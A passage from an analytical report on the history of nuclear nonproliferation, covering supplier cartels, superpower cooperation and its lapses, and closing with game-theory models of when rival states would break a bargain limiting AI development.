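Sellers want market share, and a buyer with several potential suppliers can start a bidding war. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer who plays off four suppliers at a time can form 210 different groups of bidders from ten suppliers, but only five groups from five suppliers. Competition lowers prices, which leaves the buyer more money for a weapons programme. It also encourages sellers to offer larger reactors, which produce more used fuel containing plutonium, and to ask fewer questions about what the buyer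 does with that fuel.

The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", can stop this by organising a supplier cartel. The cartel keeps enrichment and reprocessing plants from countries that lack them and insists on inspecting all of a buyer's facilities. Members can still compete to sell reactors, because a reactor alone does not give its owner material for a bomb. Exceptions require every member's consent, so any member can block such a sale.

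Gheorghe thinks the other tools are likely to fail without a cartel. A country under sanctions can still buy from a willing seller, and one that loses a plant to bombing can buy another and hide it better. Great powers that cannot form a cartel may start selling nuclear technology themselves to try to control how buyers use it. Washington and Moscow both did this in the 1950s, and each worried that the other would be too lax with India.

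In this theory, whether a cartel is possible depends on how many great powers there are and how intense their rivalry is. Five predictions follow from this, and three of them can be compared with the record up to 2014.

| Great powers | Rivalry | Predicted control of the market | Predicted spread of the bomb | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise | No such period |
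| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–74: seven new nuclear states |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise | No such period |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–90: two new nuclear states |
| One | None | Very strong | Levelling off | 1991–2014: North Korea gained the bomb, South Africa gave it up |

To see whether the market changed as the theory requires, Gheorghe used twenty archives and sources in eight languages to identify who supplied each of the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors, and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. In the early Cold War, suppliers sold enrichment and reprocessing technology with few restrictions. After the London suppliers' group began work in 1975, those sales fell sharply, and the few that went ahead came with strict inspection.

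### Three buyers

India bought its nuclear technology before the supplier countries formed a cartel. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans how many advantages a Soviet deal had. They used the same tactic on Britain and France. A British official feared "running a bad third" to the French and the Americans, and Britain soon supplied the design for a better reactor than the French one, on terms that gave India more control. American firms later built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with the reprocessing plant that produced its first plutonium in 1964.

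South Korea tried to buy nuclear technology later and had less success. It began looking for a nuclear option in 1969, when President Nixon told America's allies to do more for their own defence. President Park Chung-hee wanted a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. According to Gheorghe, American officials persuaded France to agree to withdraw its offer in exchange for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and Washington threatened to stop financing the ones it had already sold. Park's government began to back down in January 1976. American analysts had thought South Korea could have a bomb within ten years.

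The sellers certainly acted together, and Gheorghe presents this as the cartel at work, but the Soviet Union played little part. South Korea depended on the United States for protection and finance, and the United States also had influence over both of the other sellers. It might have succeeded without any understanding with Moscow, as long as Moscow did not offer Park a plant of its own, which was never likely.

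Romania is a harder case for the theory than Gheorghe allows. In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered it a reactor on condition that Romania return the used fuel, which would contain plutonium. Romania turned to the West instead. Canada offered a package so generous that the head of its reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" In 1978, when the suppliers' group was already operating, a French company sold Romania the shielded chambers it needed to extract plutonium, and asked for less intrusive inspections than the Americans wanted. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985. The cartel had slowed the programme and kept it small, but the programme ended only after the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was overthrown in the 1989 revolution.

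### Ten cases

Nine countries got the bomb between 1945 and 1990, only two of them in the last sixteen years of that period. These numbers are too small to prove that the spread of the bomb slowed. If the timing had been random, with no change in the underlying rate, two or fewer countries would have got the bomb in those sixteen years about one time in three. The long lull after 1991 is harder to attribute to chance, but only one great power was left by then, so the lull is not evidence of what two rivals can achieve together.

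The early total also includes the two superpowers, which no cartel could have stopped. States build bombs years after they buy the means to make them, so some of what happened between 1975 and 1990 reflects earlier sales. Gheorghe counts sales of whole facilities but leaves out the trade in components, a serious omission for Pakistan, whose agents bought much of its enrichment plant piece by piece.

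Two of the five predictions have no cases, because the nuclear market has not yet operated in a world of several great powers long enough to test them. Gheorghe nevertheless forecasts a sharp rise in the number of nuclear states as China and Russia challenge the United States. That forecast may be right, but so far it is based on the theory and a few early signs, such as the great powers' failure to agree on admitting India and Pakistan to the suppliers' group.

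The dates cause more problems for Gheorghe's theory, which treats the superpower rivalry as intense until 1974 and mild afterwards. Yet the superpowers helped set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and agreed the central text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1966, during the Vietnam War. The period of mild rivalry also includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tense early 1980s, when the two governments kept up their regular talks on proliferation. The nuclear trade specialist Mark Hibbs, whom Gheorghe quotes with approval, judged that they ran the suppliers' group together "without interruption" and that political strife between East and West never threatened its effectiveness. If he is right, the intensity of the rivalry mattered less than the theory requires.

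Gheorghe answers that relations were already improving in the late 1960s, and that the treaty did not close the market anyway, since India refused to sign it and tested a device six years later. Only the cartel did that, and it formed during détente. The point about the treaty is fair, but India's test also came just before the cartel, and a shock of that size might have brought the sellers together even if relations had been worse. We cannot separate the effects of détente and the test from this one case.

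So the market theory seems best at explaining how denial works. Buyers do exploit competition between sellers, and sellers who act together can cut off the most dangerous goods. The theory is much worse at explaining when rivals will agree to do this.

### Parity and Germany

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian at Roma Tre University, also doubts Coe and Vaynman's account of the superpowers' motives. Writing in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, he argues that trouble with France and China may have had some influence but was not what led the superpowers to cooperate. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, each side could destroy the other, and both needed to settle their disputes in Europe before a crisis escalated beyond their control. The United States could risk sharing nuclear weapons with its allies while it was safe itself, but once it was vulnerable, each additional country with access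 to nuclear weapons put Americans in more danger. Nuti sees nonproliferation partly as a by-product of this change.

Moscow's main concern was West Germany. Nuti cites research by the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had described the treaty as "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might be useful against China.

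Coe and Vaynman explain collusion by the effects of nuclear weapons within an alliance. But West Germany was an American ally, so their explanation largely misses the Soviet Union's strongest motive.

But Nuti's account explains the treaty's creation better than the cooperation that followed. By 1977 West Germany had ratified the treaty and the superpowers had lived with parity for years, yet Moscow still put a spy at risk to warn Washington about South Africa. Neither Germany nor the missile balance was at stake in the Kalahari. By then both governments seem to have come to dislike new nuclear states in general, though the Soviet silence over India shows that this dislike had limits.

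The dislike may also have been older than either account suggests. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, asks how the creation of the atomic energy agency and the test ban of 1963 fit a story in which collusion starts in the mid-1960s. Selezneva (2025) writes in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that each superpower had decided by itself, at the start of the nuclear age, not to give nuclear weapons to countries without them. The Soviet promise to help China and the American plans for nuclear sharing departed from that policy. On this reading, the treaty committed both governments to something each had wanted before and had been tempted to abandon.

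### American pressure, protection and weak demand

Perhaps the superpowers' partnership did less to slow the spread of nuclear weapons than either theory implies, and most of the effect came from the United States acting alone. In *The End of Inhibition*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) describe seven decades of American persuasion and coercion of both friends and enemies, which they think helped keep the spread slow.

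In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller stresses American sanctions. He argues that the threat of sanctions deters governments that depend on the United States from ever starting a nuclear weapons program. Sanctions look like a failure if one examines only the countries that suffered them, since those countries went ahead despite the threat.

Gheorghe replies that sanctions cannot stop a buyer who has another supplier. North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the cartel, and sanctions did not make them stop. But neither country depended on American goodwill, so both cases also fit Miller's argument. South Korea does not settle the dispute either, because it faced losing American money and the French plant at the same time.

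Many countries may never have wanted a bomb enough for this cooperation to matter. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, look at how threatened each potential nuclear state was, how strong it was compared with its enemies, and how well its allies protected it. A state has little use for a bomb if it has no serious enemy, and less need of one if it has a reliable protector. A weak state without a protector may want a bomb badly but fear that an enemy will attack before the bomb is finished. These conditions leave few states likely to try to build one.

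South Korea fits this explanation well, since it sought nuclear weapons when American protection began to seem doubtful. It is less clear what reassures an ally. Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, wonders how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the American promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed there.

*The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compared the main ways of fighting proliferation between 1945 and 2012. It found that lasting commitments to cooperate were the most effective at getting governments to roll back their programmes, while coercion carried the greatest risk of making things worse. Coe and Vaynman could answer that coercion is needed only for the few governments that no promise will satisfy, and that threats may be most effective at deterring countries from ever starting a programme. Even so, a system of denial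 that relies on threats alone seems a poor choice.

The collusion theory depends on weak demand for nuclear weapons, since the superpowers would never have had the resources to coerce dozens of determined states. But weak demand also reduces the number of countries that the superpowers can claim to have kept from getting the bomb. Gheorghe counts twelve countries that held or sought a nuclear option between 1975 and 1980, and thinks that many of them would have succeeded without the suppliers' group. Several of the twelve had other reasons to stop, so a handful is an easier estimate to defend.

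The Soviet Union contributed mostly through restraint. It did not sell reprocessing plants to countries that the United States had refused, and it did not try to win over American allies by offering them nuclear help. This restraint mattered because American pressure on a country such as South Korea would have been much less effective if a second superpower had been competing to sell it a plant.

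### Conditions that can be checked elsewhere

Friendly relations do not seem to be necessary, since the superpowers drafted their treaty during one proxy war and kept up their talks during another. The record suggests that rivals can work together to deny a technology to others under these conditions:

1. Each rival is already unwilling to give the technology to its own allies. Moscow had learned this from China, and Washington gave up its plan for a NATO fleet. The thing to look at is what each rival lets its closest allies have now.

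2. The agreement leaves the balance between the rivals roughly where it was. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige either superpower to scrap a single warhead. If a new bargain would make one side give up something it counts on against the other, the nuclear precedent offers much less support.

3. When one rival punishes a client, the other does not step in to help. Past embargoes are a good guide, because they show whether the other power replaced the missing goods.

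4. Few outsiders want the technology badly enough to defy both rivals, and the rest get something worth having if they go without. This means counting the serious national programmes and asking what protection or peaceful use the holders have offered.

5. A small number of sellers control something that outsiders need and cannot soon make for themselves, and all the important ones join the agreement. Enrichment and reprocessing plants played this part in the nuclear case. One seller outside the agreement was enough for North Korea.

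6. Outsiders need a long time to get from the first visible step to the finished product. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and tested a device ten years later, which gave other governments a decade in which to act, even though they wasted it.

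## How did rivalry between the nuclear powers weaken the regime?

The nuclear powers often bent their own rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, usually to help a partner state or gain an advantage over each other. They shared technology with partner states, excused a useful one, made exceptions to export rules and protected a violator from punishment. They have also let the limits on their own arsenals expire. All this damaged the nonproliferation regime, meaning the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections, export rules and penalties that support it. But rivalry did not cause all of the damage, and some of what looks like retaliation would probably have happened anyway.

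### Sharing technology to win followers

The most serious lapse came between 1954 and 1960, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, when the Soviet Union gave China much of what it needed to start building a bomb.

Mao Zedong wanted a nuclear bomb partly because the United States made atomic threats against China during the Korean War and again in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, he also expected a bomb to raise China's standing in the world. The historians Shen and Xia argue in *Between aid and restriction* (2012) that Khrushchev agreed to help in 1954 only because he needed Mao's support in a power struggle in Moscow.

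Soviet help looked peaceful at first. In a version of their study for the Wilson Center, Shen and Xia list a research reactor, a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), joint uranium mining and training for Chinese scientists. Mao intended from the start to use all this for weapons. In 1957 rivals in the Soviet leadership nearly removed Khrushchev, and Mao again backed him. That October the Soviet Union promised China missiles and a prototype atomic bomb. In June 1958 a Soviet delegation went to Beijing to explain to Chinese scientists how to make a nuclear weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum.

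The Soviet Union never delivered the prototype. In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by the government on Taiwan, and Soviet leaders saw that their ally might drag them into a war with the United States. On 20 June 1959 the CPSU Central Committee (1959), the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party, wrote to its Chinese counterpart that it could not send the prototype or the technical data. It warned that such help could give Western countries grounds to abandon the talks under way in Geneva on banning nuclear tests, and it offered China the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons instead. By August 1960 Moscow had recalled all its specialists from the programme, and China tested its bomb four years later.

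The rivalry between Washington and Moscow only partly explains why the Soviet Union helped China towards a bomb and then stopped. American threats helped make Mao want one, but Khrushchev's enemies at home made him willing to help. If the letter gave the true reason for stopping, Moscow ended its help because it wanted an agreement with the West. But that may have been an excuse, since Khrushchev already had good reason to regret the promise.

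Rivalry did more to spread civilian technology. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, ask why both superpowers gave up nuclear secrecy in the 1950s. They treat each superpower as the head of a group of subordinate states whose loyalty it had to keep. They argue that Soviet criticism made the United States look bad to its followers, which they call "competitive shaming", and pushed President Eisenhower into Atoms for Peace, the programme of December 1953 that offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology. The Soviet Union replied by "outbidding", with its own technology-sharing programme. This kind of competition needs only two suppliers who both want followers, so it may recur in AI exports.

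Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes how the United States first sent radioisotopes to friendly countries for medicine and research, then offered reactor technology, most famously at a conference in Geneva in 1955. American scientists helped willingly and presented the work as international scientific cooperation, but it was also an effort to win "hearts and minds".

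The contest led to cooperation as well as damage. Colgan and Miller argue that both superpowers came to see nuclear sharing as a threat to their dominance over weaker states, so they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their argument partly explains why the agency was founded in 1957, several years before the collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Analysts disagree about how much Atoms for Peace contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. An article for the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, accepts that the programme sped up the spread of nuclear technology and that Israel, India and Pakistan diverted American help to military use. But Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that people have exaggerated the risk of energy programmes leading to weapons. A country that starts a nuclear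 energy programme attracts more attention from foreign intelligence agencies, and it has more to lose from sanctions because it comes to depend on imported fuel and equipment. Miller also co-wrote the study that blames superpower competition for the sharing. The two arguments are compatible, because the rivals may have shared technology recklessly and been lucky that so few countries misused it.

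Reckless sales also happened without superpower rivalry. In the 1970s, France, Canada and West Germany, all American allies, went on supplying sensitive technology to Asian countries. *Inter-Continental Rebellion*, a working paper from August 2026, seeks to explain why by examining what each supplier thought it was entitled to sell, given its own nuclear history.

### Excusing a useful partner

In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid to Pakistan, as American law required, because Pakistan was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance.

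Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear efforts but "we will now set that aside for the time being", a remark Hal Brands quotes in Maddux and Macdonald's forum. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in aid, which its military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 President Reagan offered $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell Pakistan forty F-16 fighter aircraft. Congress suspended the law that had stopped the aid.

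Some members of Congress remained uneasy, and the Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan, and then George H. W. Bush, certified this every year through 1989, while the evidence against Pakistan grew. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and the aid stopped.

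The dates point to rivalry more clearly in this lapse than in any other. Pakistan pursued the same programme throughout, but the United States imposed sanctions before the Afghan war, gave Pakistan money during it and imposed sanctions again afterwards. The evidence was stronger by 1990, so Bush might have found it hard to certify in any case, but it had already been strong for some years.

Scholars disagree about how far Washington gave way. In work reviewed by the same forum, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that American opposition never fully receded, and that officials who had failed to stop a partner from building a weapon then pressed it not to test or display one. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, about two weeks after India. Brands suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate their case, and Leopoldo Nuti thinks that when Cold War strategy and nonproliferation conflicted,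 strategy "clearly trumped" nonproliferation in both Washington and Moscow. The two views are closer than they sound, because the United States stopped trying very hard to prevent a Pakistani bomb and settled for keeping it untested and out of public view.

Steady pressure probably would not have stopped Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan had begun it in 1972 after losing a war to India, and neither the sanctions of 1979 nor those of 1990 ended it. Pakistan also had another ally in China, which had its own quarrel with India and had not yet joined the treaty. Abdul Qadir Khan, who ran the Kahuta plant, later wrote that China had supplied a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons.

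So the contest over Afghanistan caused the American lapse, but nobody can show that it caused Pakistan's bomb. American officials who considered the consequences of excusing Pakistan were mostly thinking of one new nuclear state, but Khan kept operating and later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Matching exceptions

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted an inspection rule that barred most sales of reactors and fuel to India, which would not open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors because it had a weapons programme to protect. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that he would seek an exception.

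Under its nuclear deal with the United States, India would open fourteen of its twenty-two power reactors to inspectors and use the rest as it liked. American companies hoped to sell reactors to India. Many in the Bush administration also wanted a strong India as a counterweight to China. Relations between Washington and Beijing were fairly good at the time, so these officials were preparing mainly for a future rivalry.

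The group, which then had forty-five members, decides by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another bomb. They gave way on 6 September 2008, after heavy American pressure and a new statement from India that it would keep to its voluntary halt on testing. China expressed doubts near the end but did not block the decision.

China already had a partner of its own in Pakistan. Before joining the suppliers' group in 2004, China had built one power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and agreed to build another. New members may honour old contracts, so other members had little reason to object to the second reactor. In 2010 it became clear that China meant to build two more. Chinese officials said the earlier agreement covered these as well. American officials disagreed and said China needed an exemption like India's, but China never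 asked for one and the group took no action. China finished both reactors by 2017, then two much larger ones near Karachi, and at the end of 2024 work began on a fifth at Chashma.

China had been helping Pakistan for decades and would very likely have wanted to sell it more reactors even without the Indian waiver, so retaliation is at most part of the explanation. But the waiver made China's sales harder to oppose. Every member of the group had just agreed to reactor sales to one nuclear-armed country outside the treaty, which made it awkward to tell China that it couldn't sell to another.

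The physical danger from these sales is modest. Inspectors have access to all the reactors that China sold and to the fuel that India imports. Imported fuel does let India save its own scarce uranium for bombs, as critics of the Indian deal argued, but India already had bombs. The suppliers also kept their most important rule. In 2011 they agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country outside the treaty, so neither exception extends to that technology.

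The waiver for India did more harm to the bargain on which the treaty rests. Countries such as Brazil and South Korea had agreed not to build nuclear weapons and got nuclear trade as part of the reward, but India got the trade while keeping its weapons. If access to nuclear trade depends on who a country's friends are, a government deciding whether to comply has less reason to believe it will be rewarded.

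### Shielding a violator

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. For the next eleven years, China and Russia joined the other great powers in voting for successive United Nations sanctions, which by December 2017 banned North Korea's coal exports and limited its fuel imports. From 2009, a panel of eight experts investigated smuggling for the Security Council and published its findings.

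This cooperation ended in stages. From 2018 China called for the Council to relax the sanctions. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, China and Russia together vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile tests. On 28 March 2024 Russia alone vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which stopped work at the end of April. Thirteen members had voted to keep the panel and China had abstained. The Russian ambassador argued that the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date. Russia also had a more immediate interest, because the experts were looking into reports that North Korea was sending it artillery shells for the war in Ukraine, in breach of an embargo that Russia had voted for.

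Rivalry clearly caused Russia's lapse, though hostility alone had not been enough. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* points out that Russia was a leading partner in the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, a year after it seized Crimea. The war in Ukraine then made Russia depend on arms from Iran and North Korea, and it stopped using its influence against their nuclear programmes and even helped North Korea with its space programme. The United States had needed Pakistan in much the same way.

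The United States had also given Russia and China reasons, or at least excuses, for cooperating less. It left the Iran agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. People who doubt that cooperation can revive often cite these decisions. But China's reluctance to press North Korea hard predates its current quarrel with the United States. China fears that if the North Korean government collapsed, large numbers of refugees would cross the border.

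North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, before the veto and while the great powers were still cooperating against it. Joint sanctions made the programme more expensive but did not stop it. The sanctions remain in force on paper, and in October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team, which has no authority from the Security Council. The veto may have done more harm to deterrence elsewhere, because a government thinking of building a bomb can now see that penalties may weaken if it waits until a great power needs its help.

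### Racing within the upper tier

For half a century the United States and Russia could cite their agreements on long-range weapons as evidence that they were at least trying to keep the treaty's promise on disarmament. The last of these, New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026.

The war in Ukraine had badly weakened New START before the treaty expired. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 and blamed Western military support for Ukraine (The Moscow Times, *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*, 2026). Russia still kept to the numerical limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing them for a year after the treaty ended. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally answered (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Trump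 wanted a better agreement, and American officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START had left out. They also wanted China to stop expanding its arsenal.

China refused to negotiate, saying that Russia and the United States must make deep cuts first. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each. China saw no reason to accept limits designed for much larger arsenals, and the United States did not want to be bound unless China was too. The presence of a third strong power made the old two-sided agreement harder to renew, and would have done so even without the war.

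After the treaty ended, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within its limits as long as the United States did. That promise does not restore the exchange of information that had let each side check the other. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the two governments were holding no talks on the subject. A month later, the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

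The treaty's five-yearly review conference met in New York for four weeks that spring and ended without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to one sentence in the eight-page draft, which said that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the outcome a tragedy.

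Great-power rivalry only partly explains these failures. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement because of references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops were occupying, which was plainly a result of the war. But in 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and the argument in 2026 was chiefly between the United States and Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a common pattern of deadlock over a single regional dispute. The treaty also kept working after several earlier conferences failed, including those of 1980 and 1990.

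On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit between leaders of their countries. Xinhua published the full text of their four-point statement as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three of the points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

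They set no date for this dialogue and agreed to no limits on weapons. Putin admitted afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). More encouragingly, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the others cut their arsenals before it will talk, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) also reports that Trump told Xi at a separate meeting that day that both countries had an interest in keeping Iran from getting the bomb.

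Smaller countries almost immediately revived their old complaint about a condominium. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," said Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. For now the three powers have claimed the privileges of joint leadership without doing much of the work. American and Soviet officials had kept up regular talks on proliferation, but the United States and China held only one round of nuclear arms control talks, in November 2023, before China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood had seen the same change between Washington and Moscow by 2018. They wrote in War on the Rocks that cooperation on nonproliferation was no longer "largely immune" to political disputes.

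### Decay or collapse?

Despite this rivalry, only North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons since 1990. About 190 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union, and Libya abandoned its programme in 2003.

Great powers have also repaired some of the damage they did, and a rival can come to accept the rules when it has something to gain from them. China had denounced the treaty and helped Pakistan, but it wanted American reactors, and the United States attached conditions to their sale. According to the AFSA, the American diplomats' association, Chinese leaders committed themselves to nonproliferation in principle partly to qualify for that trade. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the treaty in 1992.

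The link between the great powers' arsenals and the spread of nuclear weapons also looks weaker than the treaty's critics suggest. The world's stockpile peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, when very few countries were acquiring nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear governments complain about broken disarmament promises, often with good reason, but those that decide to build a bomb are usually worried about a neighbour.

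The recent damage may still lead to new nuclear states, because building a bomb takes years and the Russian veto dates only from 2024. A country that changed its mind because of that veto, or because of the end of New START, might not have a weapon until the 2030s. There are also few new nuclear states in large part because few countries have wanted the weapons, and demand may be rising. The Quincy Institute reports growing interest in Japan and South Korea in hosting American nuclear weapons or building their own, as well as calls in Poland and Germany for American weapons to be stationed closer to Russia. All four countries are American allies, and several could build a bomb. Their decisions may depend more on whether they still trust American protection than on anything Russia or China does.

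Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the regime could fail suddenly, because a few more countries determined to get the bomb can start a rush. The Middle East is an obvious place for one to start. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. So far, though, this worry has proved wrong or at least premature. When North Korea left the treaty, South Korea and Japan did not follow, most likely because American troops stayed in both countries.

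On the evidence to date, the regime decays gradually and unevenly. The parts that need rivals to act together, such as joint sanctions, expert investigations and verified limits on arsenals, have weakened most. Rules that only require a great power to hold back have lasted better. None of the five recognised nuclear powers is known to have given a finished bomb to another country, and the ban on selling enrichment plants to countries outside the treaty stayed in place despite the quarrel over India and Pakistan. Great powers give up little by holding back and need no meetings to do it, so they can continue when relations are bad.

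The regime could collapse if two or three countries in the same region started weapons programmes within a few years of each other while the Security Council could not agree on any penalty. The Council is already close to that point over North Korea. Another failed conference or one more withdrawal would probably not be enough to cause a collapse.

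## When would a holder gain by breaking the bargain?

The nuclear powers gave up little by refusing to share their bombs, but a holder could give up far more by keeping an AI bargain. If a year or two of secret work on AI agents might put a holder permanently ahead, it has to pass up that chance every year and trust its rival to do the same.

### A choice made every year

Game theorists study such choices with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each year the two holders decide separately whether to keep the agreed limits. What the year is worth to a holder depends on both decisions:

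- R if both keep the bargain
- T if it breaks out undetected while the other complies
- P if both race openly
- S if it complies while the other breaks out

T is the largest of these payoffs, followed by R, P and S. In a single year, each holder does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get P, even though both would prefer R, which they would get by keeping the bargain.

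A holder that expects to face the same rival next year must also consider how breaking the bargain would affect later years. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year. At d = 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 per cent of the same gain today. Let k be the detection lag, the number of years between the start of a breakout and its discovery by the other holder. Suppose the other holder responds to discovery with an open race that never ends, a strategy known as grim trigger.

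A holder that complies gets R every year, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A holder that breaks out gets T for k years and P for ever after, which adds up to [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is a holder's gain from a year of undetected cheating, and the denominator is its annual loss once the race is open.

If R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the fraction is 0.5. With a detection lag of one year, the bargain holds if d is at least 0.5, so even a fairly short-sighted government would comply. With a lag of four years, d must be at least about 0.84. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a year of restraint would be worth to Washington or Beijing, but with other numbers too, governments must be more patient when detection is slower.

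At d = 0.9, the bargain can survive a detection lag of up to six years. But d also has to reflect the chance that the bargain will still exist next year. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan, will end it and start an open race, the effective weight on the future falls to 0.81. The longest lag the bargain can survive then falls to three years. Bad relations can therefore make cheating attractive well before they destroy the agreement.

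The example is an instance of a general result called the folk theorem. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) explains that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others can force on it. That is encouraging for the bargain, but an endless race is also a stable outcome of the same game, and the theorem does not predict which of the two a pair of governments will end up in.

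### A breakout that nobody can punish

All this assumes that the victim of a breakout can hit back once it finds out. A decisive advantage would take that power away.

Suppose a breakout stays hidden for one year. With probability q, it has by then given the cheat a permanent decisive advantage worth W a year. Otherwise the two holders race openly and get P. The bargain now holds if

R ≥ T(1 − d) + d[qW + (1 − q)P]

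The left side is the average yearly value of complying. The right side adds the first year's gain from cheating to the expected payoff in later years, which depends on whether the holder wins outright. With W = 10 and d = 0.9, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 1.4 + 8.1q, so q must stay below about 0.2. A holder with a one-in-four chance of winning outright would break out, even though it would probably fail and face an open race.

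Greater patience hardly helps. As d approaches 1, the first year's gain stops mattering and the limit on q becomes (R − P)/(W − P), which is 2/9 or about 0.22. In the simpler game, enough patience could sustain any bargain, because the cheat gained for a few years and lost for ever. Here a successful cheat gains for ever, so a more patient government gives more weight to the prize as well as to the punishment.

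The table gives the highest chance of a decisive advantage at which the bargain still holds, again with R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1.

| Yearly worth of a decisive advantage (W) | d = 0.7 | d = 0.9 | d close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| 20 | 6% | 9% | 11% |

The size of the prize matters much more than patience. The detection lag matters too, because a programme that stays secret longer has more time to succeed. If the chance of gaining a decisive advantage is 10 per cent in each hidden year, it is 19 per cent over two years and 27 per cent over three. With W = 10, a very patient holder would attempt a breakout that could stay hidden for three years, but not one that could stay hidden for only two.

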